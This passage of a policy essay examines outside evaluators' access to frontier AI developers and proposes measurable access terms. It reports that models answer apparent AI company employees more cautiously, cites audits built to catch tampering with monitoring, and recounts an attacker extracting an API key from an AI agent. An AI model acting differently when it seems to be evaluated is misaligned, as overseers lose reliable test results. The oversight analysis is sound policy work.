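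Critics focused on the evaluators' limited communication with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so staff can't raise concerns with the evaluators privately.

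Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the limits the article describes come from the published terms.

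OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved lists. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

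Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concluded that they don't meet Altman's pledge. He is right, judging by the published terms. The contracts openly offer less than Altman pledged, so this differs from the degraded access defined earlier. An evaluator who receives everything in such a contract will have no shortfall to report, even if their access is nothing like an employee's.

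### What an insider can notice

METR's recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of what deeper access can reveal. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in that version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

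The public statement was defensible, but readers couldn't tell how close the figure was to two. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

METR didn't need to work inside Anthropic to compare two versions of a document. Embedding should help more when evaluators don't know what to request. For example, an evaluator working inside OpenAI in April 2026 might have learned whether the company's own testers had a working copy of GPT-5.5's final safeguards while the UK's AI Security Institute had a misconfigured one. Staff could have answered that quickly if they were willing to.

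However, evaluators who see what the staff see will share their blind spots. Most Volkswagen employees presumably knew nothing about the test-detecting software, so an inspector placed in the wrong department could have spent years there without hearing of it.

The public may still learn little of what the evaluators find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

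Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speedup would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious reason, though it also suits Anthropic commercially. McCandlish added that this project had begun before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so the programme's own reports may be less heavily redacted.

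### Small teams, chosen by the company

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to that assessment for eleven weeks, or a little over six months of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

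The embedded team of six is larger but has a broader task. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and that six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with it. A team that reads only a small random sample of transcripts can easily miss a rare problem, just as an evaluator with too few test runs can miss a rare behaviour. A good search would be more likely to find the problem if the evaluators know what to search for. AI agents can read the rest, but the Hugging Face investigators found that such agents often made errors.

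The companies also choose their evaluators. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but the same power would let OpenAI reject a troublesome researcher. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

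Gyges makes the harshest case against METR's role at Anthropic. He argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

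METR's conclusion about the warning threshold is some evidence that these ties don't make it a pliable reviewer, since a company preparing to sell shares to the public would hardly have asked for that conclusion. Still, outsiders can't compare METR's reports with what an evaluator with weaker ties to the company would have written from the same evidence. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute caused concern inside the British government, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, but the government couldn't reverse it.

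### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni wrote that the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

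OpenAI gave a different account, saying that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told The Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe the leak.

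Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hadn't happened by mid-November, when METR was among the four assessors. The dismissals may affect the remaining staff for longer, regardless of who was right. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so the cautious ones will probably say less. The dismissed researchers warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers.

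OpenAI forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns. Its policy specifically recognises their right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. METR and Apollo aren't government agencies, so an employee who speaks frankly to them can't rely on that provision.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for his pledge. American regulators keep teams of resident examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal reports, attend meetings and question staff throughout the year. A 2020 study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York provides some evidence that close attention helps. It compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervisors' time. Those that got more held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly. But the study measured hours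 of supervision, so it can't show whether the examiners needed to work inside the bank.

Placing evaluators inside the company has drawbacks, as bank regulators have found. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Staff he interviewed in 2009 described a reluctance to speak up and too much deference to banks, and one said that the capture of examiners began within weeks. In 2013, an international review of another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, advised it to reconsider keeping its examiners in the banks' offices.

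Examiners can also come under pressure from the agency that employs them. The New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra in 2012 after she spent seven months examining Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether her account was true.

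Regulators try to limit these pressures by rotating examiners, and federal law requires senior examiners to wait a year after leaving the regulator before working for a bank they recently oversaw. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotation would be harder in AI evaluation because few people have the necessary experience and the companies don't want evaluators to carry secrets to a rival.

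The larger difference is legal. A national bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. They may examine all of its affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The closest equivalent in AI is the European Commission's power to demand the same levels of access that a developer's employees have, but the Commission has not publicly used this power.

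Legal powers don't help if supervisors hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them.

Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, but supervisors can still act on them because they can order a bank to change its behaviour without telling the public why. METR can't order Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything. Its influence depends largely on persuading others, so a redaction that would barely hinder a bank supervisor can take away much of that influence.

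## What access terms would make poor access visible and costly?

Evaluators who can't give a developer orders depend on what their agreement promises and on what they can tell the public if the developer doesn't meet it. Under most public access terms, the parties could dispute whether anyone broke them. Evaluators and researchers have proposed several improvements since 2025, but most lack numbers that would settle such a dispute.

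### Existing proposals

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. NPR describes it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" with a list of questions about how an evaluation was run and about conflicts of interest. The public knows that SecureBio lost a day with OpenAI's Astra only because SecureBio answered these questions. Its answers give the agreed time, the actual time and the standard's figure, so readers can calculate how far the actual time fell short of the other two.

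AEF-1 is vaguer about access to the model itself. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. A developer and an evaluator could disagree about what is sufficient without either being obviously wrong.

In the same year, Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards", which according to Goyal and colleagues are a standard way to describe an evaluation, including the level and type of access. A card could help a reader distinguish a clean result after three days of black-box testing from one after two months with access to the model's internals. But it can only describe the access that the developer chose to give.

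Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tie the strength of an auditor's conclusion to the access the auditor had. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few documents and company statements | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
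| AAL-2 | Months | Partial view of the internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | Full internals of all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
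| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. But auditors at AAL-1 largely accept the company's statements without checking them, and at AAL-2 they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to deal with deception, but neither was feasible when the paper was published in January 2026. For now, evaluators working at the lower levels need easy ways to detect poor access.

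METR's proposals cover particular kinds of work. One from August 2026 deals with access for investigators of serious incidents, and another, published on 14 October, deals with assessing how well companies monitor their own AI systems. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another monitoring assessment with METR, according to a company announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

### Eight terms

A developer and an evaluator could address most of the known shortfalls with eight terms.

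| Term | Shortfall it addresses | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement names one model version and its settings, and the developer gives notice of any change | Silent updates, model substitution, wrong safeguards | The model's fingerprint changes without notice |
| Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own testers, apart from exceptions with written reasons | Weaker tools or a faulty version for outsiders | The developer's testers had something that evaluators didn't, and no written exception covers it |
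| Evaluators can complete a minimum number of runs | Low rate limits, slow service | The count falls short |
| The clock stops when the service fails | Faults that use up a short window | Access ends before the evaluator has had the agreed hours |
| Both sides keep logs | Disputes about who caused a fault | The two logs disagree, or one is missing |
| Evaluators can interview staff in private | Documents that leave questions open, staff afraid to talk | The company refuses an interview or insists on sitting in |
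| The evaluator publishes every limit on its access | Readers who mistake a constrained test for a full one | The developer removes a limit from the report |
| No favourable conclusion rests on evidence withheld from the evaluator | Missing evidence that counts in the company's favour | The report endorses a claim that the evaluator couldn't check |

The developer can identify the model version by supplying a hash of the weights, and the evaluator can fingerprint the model on the first day and repeat the check throughout the test. Brundage and colleagues include a similar check at AAL-2 to confirm that customers get the model that auditors examined. They also want an auditor's findings to lapse when the model, its safeguards or the way customers reach it changes materially. There is no agreed threshold yet for a material change, so the developer and evaluator would have to set one in advance.

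Parity works better when combined with a minimum standard of service, because everyone can get equally bad service, as telecoms regulators found. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the European Commission's power to demand every level of access that a developer's employees have, partly because spelling out such powers reduces the risk of long legal battles. But parity may not be enough after an incident, since in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's own researchers couldn't query the main model either. An agreement about incidents therefore also has to require the developer to keep the models in working order until the investigators finish.

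For some tests, evaluators should look like customers to the model. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce reported in August 2026 that models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. A developer should therefore not label the evaluator's account in any way the model can read.

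Interviews matter because evaluators can be given more documents than they can review. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily."

Staff also have to feel able to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that after OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, he wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals. Whoever is right, the company could reduce the fear by listing in writing the topics that staff may not discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish them for discussing anything else.

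The last term is close to the rule for financial auditors whose client limits the scope of an audit. If a developer withholds evidence for a good reason, the evaluator reports that it couldn't reach a conclusion. But if a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an "adverse inference", which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company, with arbitration if the two sides disagree.

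The rule covers only evidence that the evaluator never saw. Evidence that the evaluator saw and the developer then redacted can still support a conclusion, as long as the report marks the redaction. Otherwise a developer would gain nothing by showing evaluators confidential material.

### A vague clause made measurable

AEF-1's phrase "sufficient technical access" could become a clause like this one:

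> The developer will provide the model version in Annex A, with the safeguards in Annex B, for 480 hours of working service. The evaluator must be able to complete at least 3,000 runs of up to 200,000 tokens each in that time, including at least 750 in every 120 hours. A run that ends in a server error, a rate-limit error or a timeout does not count. An hour does not count as working service if more than 5% of the evaluator's test requests get no valid answer within 30 seconds.

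The 480 hours are 20 days of round-the-clock service. The 3,000 runs suit a search for behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and an evaluator with a different question would choose a different number. The runs need up to 600 million tokens, or about 21,000 tokens a minute if spread over the whole period. The evaluator should ask for more, perhaps 50,000 a minute, to leave time for repeats.

The test requests are short prompts that the evaluator's software sends once a minute. The 30-second time limit comes from the EU's banking rules. It applies only to these short prompts, because a long task can legitimately take much longer. An error message doesn't count as a valid answer, however quickly it arrives.

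An hour fails if four or more of its 60 test requests fail. If a healthy service lost 1% of requests at random, about one hour in 300 would fail, adding roughly an hour and a half to the whole test. Real faults come in clusters, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that ordinary glitches would bring little penalty under the clause.

Suppose the evaluator has been working for five days, or 120 hours, at 50,000 tokens a minute. With perfect service, it would have finished 1,800 full-length runs. But the service failed for 40 of those hours and worked normally for the rest, so the evaluator has finished 1,200. The clock shows 80 hours used, and the evaluator has 400 hours left. Nobody has broken the agreement or has to argue about blame, but the developer would breach it if it still closed the account on day 20.

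In another case, the developer answers every test request promptly but has capped the account at 5,000 tokens a minute. By the fifth day, the evaluator has completed 180 runs instead of the 750 due, so the breach is clear. At that pace, the evaluator would end with 720 runs. Its chance of seeing the rare behaviour would be about 51% instead of 95%, and if it didn't see the behaviour, it could rule out only rates above about one in 240.

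The evaluator might also have caused the shortfall, for example by sending too few requests. Comparing the two logs can show who caused it. If the evaluator's log shows 10,000 requests sent and the developer's log shows only 9,000 received, the problem is probably in the evaluator's software or the network. If all 10,000 arrived and the developer's servers rejected 1,000 with rate-limit errors, the developer's cap was the cause, unless the evaluator had exceeded the agreed rate. The logs need only times, token counts, version numbers and error codes. The developer doesn't have to store the questions, so the evaluator can keep them secret.

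None of this shows why the developer set a low cap, but the clause applies whatever the reason. Similarly, American drug inspectors can treat an unreasonable delay as obstruction without proving what the manufacturer wanted to hide.

### What a breach should cost

Disclosure is the easiest penalty to introduce, because it requires only a contract. But evaluators depend on the companies they would be exposing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator may therefore not report a week of slow access. Evaluators could be frank more easily if every report listed the agreed and actual access, even when everything went well, because they wouldn't have to decide whether to complain. Apollo Research's reports on OpenAI will at least list the questions it couldn't assess.

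Losing a clean report hurts a developer more if someone requires one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, and that they require leading companies to show explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would have a financial reason to read the list of missing evidence.

The threat of a delayed release is probably the strongest incentive for a developer racing its rivals to provide good access. If a model can't go on sale until the evaluator has had its 480 hours, each day of lost access costs the developer a day of sales. Engineers who would otherwise serve paying customers first then have a reason to fix the fault quickly. But an honest developer with a broken data centre would lose sales too, and an evaluator could hold up a release by exaggerating its problems, so someone independent would have to rule on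 disputes within a day or two. For minor updates, marking the report "incomplete" is more proportionate than delaying the release.

Fines suit developers that refuse access altogether, lie about it or repeatedly fall short, but they are a poor response to a single brief lapse. A contract could require the developer to pay for poor service, but if the evaluator received the payments, it would profit from reporting failures.

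### Which terms need a law?

A developer could agree to all eight terms voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, supports rigorous outside assessments "where appropriate", but leaves its members to decide where they are appropriate. Without a law, nobody can force an unwilling developer to accept the terms, fine it or stop it from releasing a model early. Employees would also need a law to be sure of protection, since an agreement between their employer and an evaluator might not give them rights they could enforce in court.

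The EU can demand access and impose fines. In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest toward such powers. Its governor has signed SB 315, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes auditors' access to non-public information as becoming a legal obligation. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have experts outside the companies judge whether safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). If the law let each company set the terms of access, a company could still give these experts only four days and a low rate limit.

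A law can also fail because its definitions are too narrow. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet its definition. A law on access could avoid this problem by setting minimums for the most capable models and letting a regulator update them. It could also keep a general ban on obstruction to cover cases that nobody foresaw.

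### Trade secrets and security

Developers worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. Other industries manage this risk by letting a small team read sensitive documents in a closed room, or by keeping anyone who sees the documents out of decisions where they would have a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically and records of every file an evaluator opens.

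Redactions are harder to agree on. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, he reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which starts from that position has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since a company with no right to redact would probably show evaluators much less. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, said redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". This is a good reason to have someone other than the developer rule on disputed redactions.

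Evaluators also have secrets, especially their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is difficult to fully trust evaluators' results if they don't have privacy. MINT Research reports that Google has taken part in a pilot in which, according to Google's own researchers, the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a similar arrangement on secure Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

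The two incidents that METR reported in August 2026 give some support to the security worry. The API key stolen in March was on a personal cloud server, where a METR researcher was running AI agents through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login, and an attacker who found the site asked one of the agents for the key and got it. The attacker got free computing but no secrets, because the key worked only for public models and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive.

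The second incident, in May, gives developers more cause for concern. While hackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching one of its databases. The database was supposed to hold only material from public models, but someone had mistakenly included some output from restricted ones. An outside security researcher reported the flaw to METR, which paid a reward and found no sign that the hackers had used it. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

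A developer could reasonably respond by demanding better security before it shares an unfiltered model. Allowing fewer runs or days wouldn't have prevented either incident. A separate key for each evaluation, with an expiry date and a spending limit slightly above the agreed number of tokens, would have helped more. METR couldn't set a spending limit on the stolen key at the time. Comparing the developer's log with METR's would probably also have exposed the theft sooner, because the developer's log would have contained three weeks of requests that were missing from METR's.

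### Cost and smaller developers

A whole audit is estimated to cost $300,000 to more than $1 million, mostly for people's time at both the developer and the evaluator. Computing is a small part of that, since 3,000 runs cost around $30,000 at the UK institute's average price per attempt. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint one person to deal with evaluators, and that both sides use a common standard so they don't negotiate every contract from scratch.

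Who pays evaluators matters, as well as how much. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum as a convener. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But the companies as a group could still underfund the pool, so it would need a board they didn't control.

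A million-dollar audit could ruin a start-up. Brundage and colleagues would expect AAL-2 only from the most advanced companies, such as those that had, in the past year, released a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. A smaller developer with a less capable model could still name its version, keep logs and disclose the limits on access, since these steps are inexpensive. Stopping the clock when access fails may also suit it better than a penalty, because a company that rents its servers can't always prevent a failure.

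### Meeting the numbers and missing the point

A developer could game any measure of access. It could answer short test requests quickly while leaving long runs slow, or provide most of the capacity in a short period when the evaluator isn't ready to use it. It could also coach its staff before interviews. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

Using measures that can be checked against each other makes this harder. A developer that favours the test requests will still fall behind on completed runs, and the minimum for every 120 hours rules out a single burst at the end. Evaluators can vary the test requests so that they resemble the start of a real task. Coaching is harder to catch, but evaluators can choose whom to interview at short notice and compare what several people remember with the records.

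An evaluator that wanted more time could also abuse the terms by flooding the service with requests until it failed, and then claiming the lost hours back. The clause that restores lost time should therefore exclude failures that occur while the evaluator exceeds the agreed request rate.

Some ways of degrading access will still meet every numerical requirement in the agreement. To cover them, the agreement also needs a general clause, like the EU's ban on constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A general clause is weak protection on its own, because the two sides can argue for weeks about what it means. If the agreement also sets numerical requirements, the two sides would need the general clause only for problems those requirements missed.
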